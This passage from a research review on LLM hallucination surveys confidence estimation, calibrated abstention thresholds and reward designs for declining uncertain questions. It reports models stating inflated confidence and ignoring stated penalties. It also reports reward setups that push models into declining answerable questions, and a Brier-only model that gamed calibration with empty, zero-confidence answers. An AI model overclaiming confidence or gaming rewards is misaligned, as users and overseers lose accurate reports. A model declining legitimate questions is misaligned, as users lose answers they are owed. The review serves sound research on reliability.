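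Sorting replies into three categories is also difficult in practice. Moon used the same kind of rubric with smaller open models and had another language model grade the replies. About 13% of the replies declared an abstention in their first sentence, and the grader counted a further 8% as abstentions even though they did not. For one reasoning model, the grader found abstentions in 20% of replies, while a rule that looked only for explicit phrases in the first sentence found them in 1%. A model's score at a high penalty could depend heavily on which method the test uses.

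### How much do benchmarks explain?

Kalai and colleagues say that benchmark scores influence which data, designs and training methods developers choose, and that accuracy scores therefore help hallucination persist. This is plausible, but they show only that accuracy scoring would count against a useful check. They don't document a case in which a developer rejected one for that reason. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it abstained on half of SimpleQA and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor.

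*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them in an experiment. It presents its own tests as a complement to their argument rather than a correction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that benchmarks reward guessing, but adds another cause that changing the benchmarks would not remove, human raters' preference for confident answers. OpenAI is more cautious in its own summary than its critics sometimes allow, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but are part of the reason hallucinations persist.

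The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* remarks that the idea isn't new. OpenAI agrees that penalties for wrong answers aren't new, citing exams with negative marking and earlier research, and the preprint credits Wu and colleagues with prompts that already stated such penalties. The preprint claims that its new contribution is the call to change the main benchmarks rather than add a few separate uncertainty tests.

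### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric can measure judgement about when to abstain only if models respond to the stated number. The frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did so to some extent, but other studies have found a much weaker response.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam. They penalised wrong answers by between 0.1 and 100 points. The models kept answering almost everything, even at penalties where they should have abstained on most questions. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

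The researchers then asked each model for its confidence and applied Chow's threshold themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, the average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. All ten models improved, but they still scored below the zero they would have received by always abstaining. Their stated confidence was too high for the rule to work properly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reported an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence and accuracy differed by about 50 points.

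The wording of an instruction to abstain strongly affects whether a model follows it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain on multiple-choice questions when their confidence fell below a given threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

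Moon separated the effect of the wording from that of the number. The study used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of post-training. Each answered 500 factual questions under the rubric from the *Nature* experiment, with and without an extra line that told it to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

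| | No rubric | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line made the models abstain on most questions, but raising the threshold did not make them abstain more. Without the line, a stricter threshold lowered abstention by about 5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires. The high abstention with the line could in principle be sensible if a model believed that nearly all its answers were more likely wrong than right. But that can't explain the drop without the line, unless the stated threshold itself changed how likely the models thought they were to be right.

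In a further test, Moon showed a model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked it whether to submit the answer or abstain, so the model didn't have to estimate anything. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the average was 0.04. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did much better, at 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

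Results from these small models may not generalize well to the best systems of late 2026, and the *Nature* results suggest that larger models respond more. But a high abstention rate under an open rubric isn't enough to show that a model weighs the stakes. The test has to compare several thresholds and check which questions the model declines at each.

A developer can also leave the model out of the decision whether to answer, as Wang and colleagues did. Moon adjusted a confidence estimate to match the share of right answers on questions with known answers, then had an outside program submit an answer only if the estimate exceeded t. The share of questions answered now fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, this method scored clearly better than the extra line. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on TriviaQA questions and applied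 it to PopQA questions, the program answered too many at the 75% threshold and scored worse than abstaining on every question.

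## How a system can estimate that it is about to be wrong

Moon's outside program could apply a threshold only because it had an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. Such an estimate can come from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, the model's stated confidence, the agreement among repeated answers, or a small classifier, called a probe, that reads the network's internal activity. Outsiders can get stated confidence and repeated answers from any chatbot, but companies often withhold token probabilities and internal activity.

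### Token probabilities

The estimate that requires the least computation uses probabilities the model has already computed. Suppose the model replies "Mia Holdner was born in April", where each word is one token, and it gave "April" a probability of 30% and the other five words 99% each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 29%, which reasonably reflects the doubt about the month. But the product shrinks with every added word, so a long true answer can score lower than a short false one. Many methods therefore use the geometric mean instead, which is 81% here because the five high-probability words raise it.

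Neither figure separates uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about its wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". A variant called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and measuring the probability the model assigns to "True".

Post-training can make these probabilities nearly constant, as well as overconfident in the way an earlier section described. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. Many of the models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one multiple-choice option, whatever the question, so a threshold could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's instruction-following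 models were an exception. Results for reasoning models varied by company, with gpt-oss and Magistral showing the same concentration, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out.

### Stated confidence

A system can also ask the model to give an answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The paper used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one contributes 0.81. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence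 scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not measure calibration alone, but a model that scores worse than honest guessing is badly overconfident.

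Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. In one of the two test conditions, GPT-5.6-sol stated confidence below 90% for only 5 of 123 answers. Four of those five were wrong, but so were about 22 of the other 118. Abstaining whenever confidence was below 90% would therefore have removed less than a sixth of the errors.

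Stated confidence was even less reliable on the long scientific answers that Müller and colleagues collected. The models gave only a few different values, mostly high ones, and these values showed no relation to accuracy in models trained to follow instructions. The gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on hard questions.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model guesses, its guesses should vary from one attempt to the next. Semantic entropy measures this variation in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

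1. Ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. Generate one more answer at a low temperature, as the reply to show the user.
2. Group the ten answers by meaning. Compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, and add it to a group if each of the two answers implies the other in the context of the question. Otherwise, start a new group. Another language model judges the implications.
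3. Let p be the share of answers in each group, and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

This version, which counts answers, needs no access to token probabilities. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers and performs about the same. For Mia Holdner's month of birth, the results might be:

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
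| 10 April | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 7 April, 2 March, 1 May | 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.80 |
| Ten different months | 10 × 0.1 × 2.303 | 2.30 |

The entropy is a score for the question, so it doesn't depend on which reply the system shows. In the second row, it is 0.80 for both "April" and "May". A simpler score is the number of samples that agree with the reply, which would be 7 for "April" and 1 for "May". The two-answer check in the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues is the smallest version of this simpler score.

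Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 2023 models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe. The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and so measured uncertainty where there was none.

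A long text makes many claims, so ten versions of it will almost never all mean the same thing. In one test on biographies written by GPT-4, researchers split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared the claim with new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true, though the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

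Müller and colleagues provide larger and more recent evidence on long answers, with 685,000 responses that averaged up to 2,403 tokens on the hardest question set. Of the four methods they compared, only agreement on the final answer gave well-calibrated confidence. That is encouraging for reasoning tasks, but every correct answer was a number or a multiple-choice option. On the multiple-choice sets, the models judged separately whether each option was right, which is easier than producing an answer. The result doesn't show that agreement would work for a legal memo with no single conclusion.

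The other drawback is the amount of computation required. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the method takes about ten full generations per question, and that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of generations. Ten answers that all differ require 45 comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same performance with 41% fewer generations on average by estimating the entropy with Bayesian statistics.

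### Probes

A probe estimates whether an answer is right from the vector of numbers at one point in the network, without repeated sampling. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. To learn the weights, developers need questions on which they know whether the model was right. The policy that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the commit-abstain circuit is related to this method.

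Researchers have adapted probes to several uses:

- *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single internal state. They carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but did not match methods that actually sample.
- *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented name or other entity, so a system can flag it while the model is still writing.
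- *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a separate open model read an answer along with the retrieved documents, and probes that model instead. This also works for closed chatbots. It detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, though only in English and not in specialized fields such as medicine or law.

Probes often fail on unfamiliar material. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined ReDeEP, a leading detector that had an AUROC of 0.73 on a benchmark of three tasks. In one task, turning structured data into text, 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's replies contained hallucinations, compared with about half in the other two. A rule that flagged every reply to that task and nothing else reached 0.71. Within the individual tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.40 to 0.64. When the researchers trained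 or tuned five detectors on this benchmark and tested them on another, all scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) partly explains why a probe trained in one domain may fail in another. The network's internal representations of true and false statements differ mainly in their average position, so a simple probe can separate them, but the direction of the difference changes between domains. A probe therefore needs new labeled examples for each domain, although a modest number may be enough. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found that, outside the training domain, a method based on the model's output confidence did better than probing.

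Even on familiar questions, no single method is best for every model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe on trivia questions. Semantic entropy did better for a small Llama model (0.88 against 0.81), the probe did better for a small Qwen model (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied for a Gemma model. A score combining both usually did better than entropy alone.

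### When a model repeats the same error

If all ten samples give April as Mia Holdner's birth month but she was born in March, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if April were correct. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover such errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training text.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call them self-consistent errors. They count an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. They tested how well each method told these errors, and errors that varied, from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions:

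| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because it measures variation between answers and these errors have none. The drop in the other methods' performance is more informative, because it does not follow from the definition. The probes here were trained and tested on the same kind of question, so their figures are close to a best case.

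Tan and colleagues found that as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied when the same question was repeated became much rarer, while errors that stayed the same each time remained about as common or increased slightly. If this holds for today's much larger models, comparing repeated answers will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A second model helps because different models rarely repeat the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The method in the last row of the table therefore adds a probe on a second model that reads the answer. In one test with a much larger second model, the best mixture of the two probes gave the original model's probe no weight. Part of the gain may come from consulting a model that knows more, in which case the larger model could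 answer the question itself.

Conflicting documents can cause the same failure. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave GPT-4o ten questions with two sources that contradicted each other. A filter that combined agreement, stability under rewording and overlap with the sources let through answers to seven, because the model kept choosing the same source. Instructing the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient made it decline all ten, but also one of ten answerable questions. The test is tiny and the model old, but the result shows why agreement should not be the only check.

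### Choosing a threshold

To turn a score into a decision, a developer runs the system on questions with known answers and tries different cut-offs. Two numbers describe each cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The following invented results are for 1,000 questions, with the number of agreeing samples out of ten as the score:

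| Answer if at least | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agrees (always) | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 agree | 800 | 160 | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| 7 agree | 600 | 72 | 60% | 12% | 7.2% |
| 9 agree | 400 | 32 | 40% | 8% | 3.2% |
| 10 agree | 200 | 12 | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |

Phillips and colleagues choose the most permissive cut-off whose selective risk meets a target on such a set. With a target of 20%, the system would answer whenever at least five samples agree. But selective risk is an average over all the answers given, and lowering the cut-off from seven to five adds 200 answers, of which 88 (44%) are wrong. A developer who knows the error penalty L should instead compare the added answers' 56% chance of being right with the correctness threshold t. The added answers are worth giving at L = 1, where t is 50%, but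 not at L = 3, where t is 75%.

In the last row, 6% of the answers are wrong even though all ten samples agree. No stricter cut-off exists to filter out these self-consistent errors. Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on biomedical questions. Entropy-based methods could not bring the selective risk down to 15% without declining nearly every question, but adding a correctness probe lowered the floor.

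Some abstention is unavoidable even with a perfect score. In the example, the model has 700 right answers. If at most 10% of the answers given may be wrong, the system can give no more than about 700/0.9 = 778 answers and must decline the other 222 or so. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the general formula. If μ is the error rate without abstention and α is the target error rate, the system must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. On one set of real search questions, five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% target would require declining at least 78%. A developer can compare μ with α before building anything to see whether the target is realistic.

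### Conformal abstention

A cut-off that meets the target on 1,000 test questions may miss it on the next 1,000 by chance. Conformal abstention adds a margin for this. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, choose the lowest cut-off for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions. With n = 1,000 and a target of 10%, the system may give at most 99 wrong answers on the calibration set. Among the cut-offs in the table, the lowest that qualifies is seven agreeing samples, with 72. With fewer than nine calibration questions, even zero wrong answers would not be enough, and the system would have to decline everything.

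The rule guarantees that the probability of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over the possible calibration sets. This holds for any model and any score, although a poor score leads to more abstention. The rule counts errors as a share of all questions, including those declined, so more than 10% of the answers a user receives can be wrong. At the cut-off of seven, the selective risk is 12%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count errors this way because a stricter cut-off can then never increase the risk. Their proof requires this property, which selective risk lacks. The guarantee also does not apply to each type of question separately.

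One test of the method used Gemini Pro and scored confidence by how well the model's greedy answer agreed with ten sampled answers. On a set of scheduling puzzles with some long answers, with a 10% target error rate and the largest calibration set, the system declined 11% of the questions. When it used token probabilities as the score instead, it declined 22% and had a slightly higher error rate. The two scores performed about equally well on trivia questions with short answers.

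The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one fixed source satisfy this assumption, but real users' questions may not, because they can be harder or concern other subjects. Suppose a system calibrated on ordinary trivia starts receiving questions about common misconceptions. If all ten samples agree on 40% of these questions, and half of those unanimous answers are wrong, the system gives wrong answers to at least 20% of all the questions, twice the target. The formula cannot account for this change, because it uses only the calibration data.

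Kotte measured the effect by setting abstention cut-offs on one dataset and applying them to another. In 16 of these transfers, the model would have exceeded the target error rate if it had answered every question. With the cut-offs, its error rate on the questions it answered (the selective risk) still exceeded the target in 14 of the 16. A method that adjusts the cut-off after each answer failed in the same 14 cases, although it did help when the questions changed gradually.

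One remedy is to set separate cut-offs for different groups of questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single cut-off exceeded its limit in 31% to 39% of trials when the mix shifted towards harder questions, while separate cut-offs stayed at or near the limit. However, the system answered fewer questions with separate cut-offs. In one comparison, it answered 85% of questions with a single cut-off and 48% with cut-offs by subject and difficulty. The approach also requires calibration data for every group that users' questions will come from.

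Xie and colleagues instead apply conformal calibration to over-abstention in reasoning models. Their early-stopping system counts phrases of doubt, such as "impossible to determine", in a model's written reasoning and stops the model when they become unusually frequent. They calibrate the system only on well-posed problems, so they don't need to predict how users will phrase defective ones. The guarantee limits how often the system interrupts a well-posed problem, not how many wrong answers it lets through. It too assumes exchangeability, which the researchers say real deployments rarely satisfy, so they also tested the system on problems that differed from the calibration set.

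## How models are trained to decline or express doubt

The cut-offs in the previous section work outside the model, where a program uses a score to decide whether to withhold an answer. Developers can also train the model itself to say "I don't know" or to state how sure it is. The first methods used example answers, and most recent ones use reinforcement learning.

### Example answers that admit doubt

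In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method that later papers often use for comparison. They asked the model each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the example if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it didn't. They kept the correct answer in every example and fine-tuned the model on all of them. In a variant, they asked each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure, so the sorting needed no answer key.

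Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model declined to answer 97% of questions with false premises, compared with 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. That test contained no answerable questions, so it didn't measure how often the model declines questions it could answer. On answerable questions, the models' confidence usually separated right answers from wrong ones better after this training than after ordinary fine-tuning, though not in every test on unfamiliar subjects. The method allows only two levels of doubt, which the researchers list as a limitation.

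In later work, researchers usually replace the training answer with "I don't know" when the model got the question wrong, and some still call this R-Tuning. The model is then no longer trained to state facts it never learned, but it also answers fewer questions correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that accuracy fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

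One of the two reasons they give is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may know one minor actor's birthday and not another's, but represent the two questions almost identically, so training it to say "I don't know" to one makes it say the same to the other.

The other reason is that the labels go out of date. Developers sort the questions before training, but training changes what the model can recall. If the model fails a question at first, developers label it "I don't know". Training on related questions may later make the answer recoverable, but the label still teaches the model to decline. To see how common this is, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well. The probability of the right option rose on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where it had started below 50%. Some of those rises may have been small,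 so the share of labels that became wrong could be below 69%. Zhu and colleagues remove the questions that improve during this brief fine-tuning from the "I don't know" set.

### Three rewards compared

Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels, because it scores the answers that the model currently gives. The outcome depends on the reward. The ordinary one gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which, as an earlier section explained, discourages abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use three values: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

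reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. These are the average rewards when the model's best answer has a 30% or an 80% chance of being right:

| Reward | Response | 30% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | Answer | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Right or wrong only | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Three-valued | Answer | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Three-valued | "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
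| Correctness plus Brier | Answer, stating 30% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Correctness plus Brier | Answer, stating 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Correctness plus Brier | Answer, stating 100% | −0.40 | 0.60 |

The first reward favors answering in both columns. The second is the same as an error penalty L of 1, so answering pays above 50%. With the third, the honest figure earns the most in each column. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward is

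p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence, q, equals the real chance that the answer is correct, p. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. It gains nothing by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and truthfully stating 0% confidence.

The three-valued reward is a special case of this formula in which the model can state only 100% or 0%. It would earn 1 or −1 when it stated 100%, and always 0 when it stated 0%.

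Other scoring rules that reward honest confidence can fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that is 30% sure of its answer earns −0.31 on average if it reports that confidence, but 0 if it gives an answer certain to be wrong and reports 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tried both penalties on a toy task, predicting the next draw from five options after seeing at most five draws. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, so its accuracy was 0. The model trained with the Brier penalty reached 34%. On a real question set, the logarithmic version did not fail this way and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

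### Results with the three-valued reward

Wei and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as shares of all questions:

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
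| None | 32% | 53% | 38% | 54% |
| "I don't know" labels | 20% | 34% | 40% | 49% |
| Right or wrong only | 37% | 63% | 52% | 48% |
| Three-valued | 31% | 21% | 44% | 19% |

When the model answered without documents, training with the three-valued reward cut errors by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained this way declined to answer 85% and got the rest wrong, while some of the other versions were wrong nearly every time.

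Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. As the reward increased, abstention on CRAG with documents rose from 15% to 24% and then 34%, and wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%. They conclude that 0 is best, but they judge by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score at L = 1. At L = 3, the version trained with 0.5 would have scored highest.

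### Collapse into declining everything

The three-valued reward can also teach a model to decline far too often. Suppose eight attempts at a hard question produce six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so both abstentions score above average and training makes abstaining more likely. Early in training, most groups that contain abstentions are like this one, and the model also starts to abstain on questions it could have answered. Once all eight attempts are abstentions, their rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that question.

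Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap in *KARL*. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 83% of Natural Questions after three-valued training and answered 12% correctly, down from 23% before training.

Their alternative checks each group of attempts for a right answer. If there is one, abstaining costs a point, just like a wrong answer. If there is none, abstaining earns a point. The check uses the model's latest attempts, so it can't go out of date in the way that fixed labels do. In the first stage of training, part of the data also uses the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, which ignores groups made up only of errors and abstentions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which trained on Natural Questions only, were:

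| Training | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong | Biomedical questions: right | Biomedical questions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 55% | 56% | 44% |
| Three-valued | 35% | 12% | 39% | 4% |
| KARL | 43% | 17% | 58% | 10% |

KARL recovers many right answers but also lets more errors through. It scores higher than the three-valued version only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.5 points on Natural Questions, or about 3.4 on the biomedical questions. KARL's reward also punishes abstaining on any question that the model gets right at least once in eight attempts. This test is lenient, since a question that the model gets right only one time in ten has a 57% chance of passing it. For high-stakes uses, the more cautious three-valued version might be better.

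### Stating a confidence instead of staying silent

A model that states its confidence doesn't have to choose between guessing and saying nothing. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They left out one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the questions to give the model reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and how confident it was.

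They measured calibration by sorting the answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. They call this average the expected calibration error, and they also computed the AUROC of the stated confidence:

| | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
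| Right or wrong only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training the model to report honest confidence lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and not at all on the other datasets. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the model rewarded only for correct answers was asked to analyze its doubts, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

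The reward for correct answers is essential. When the researchers continued training a model with the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

If a model states its confidence as a number, an outside program can also set the threshold for accepting an answer, such as 50% for a quiz and 90% for a drug dose. The three-valued reward instead trains the model to use a 50% threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and to state its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. They argue that such a reward teaches a model only whether its confidence in an answer is above or below the threshold, although this model had also never been trained to state its confidence as a number.

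### Hedging without information

A model could pass a calibration test by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier reward mildly penalizes this. If the model has a 30% chance of being right on half of the questions and an 80% chance on the other half, reporting those probabilities earns 0.365 on average, while reporting 55% every time earns about 0.30.

AUROC identifies such a model because constant confidence scores exactly 0.5. The Brier-trained model scored 0.69, so its confidence is informative but far from perfect. Calibration error alone can also mislead when a model's accuracy happens to match its habitually high confidence. The model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything, and it looked well calibrated on one set of common-sense questions because it got about 90% of them right.

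The same check applies to words. If answers that contain "probably" are right 70% of the time and those that contain "possibly" 30% of the time, readers can use the words to judge how likely an answer is to be right. They can't if both groups are right half of the time. Damani and colleagues review several ways of training a model to express confidence that matches its accuracy. One fine-tunes the model to predict its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. Another uses a probe to estimate the chance that an answer is right, and trains the model to write a reply that matches the estimate. A third adds a second model as a listener and bases the reward on how confident the listener judges the speaker to be.

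### Abstain-R1: declining and saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user how to get an answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is wrong with them. For example, if a user asks for x² + y given only that x is positive and cos(arctan(x)) = x, the model should decline and explain that y is undefined.

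They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning followed, on the collection of altered competition problems from Song and colleagues, with about 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
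| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A separate 3-billion-parameter model compared each explanation with a reference during training, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in the final test. That test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions:

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined, right explanation |
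|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (starting model) | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 13% | 47% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 9% | 34% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72% | 12% | 57% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 11% | 58% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 9% | 52% | 47% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than any of the larger models and explained more of them correctly, but it also had the highest rate of over-abstention. Part of its lead came from familiarity with the kind of reply the test required. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model declined 59% of the unanswerable questions and explained 44% correctly. Given the same examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 66%, explained 60% correctly, and answered 71% of the answerable questions correctly. The Qwen model therefore beat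 Abstain-R1 on explanations and answers and nearly matched it on declining.

Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time. Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, over-abstention rose from 20% to 36%. Without the first stage of example answers, the model declined almost as often, but the share of unanswerable questions for which it gave the right explanation fell from 55% to 9%. Dropping the reward for explanations lowered that share only to 50%, so the model learned to explain mostly from the examples. A version trained without unanswerable questions got 68% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1, but declined only 4% of the unanswerable ones.

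Like the models that Song and colleagues trained, Abstain-R1 learns to spot flawed questions but not to say when a sound question is too hard for it. Its reward even discourages saying so, because it deducts a point for answering "I don't know" to a sound question but nothing for a wrong answer.

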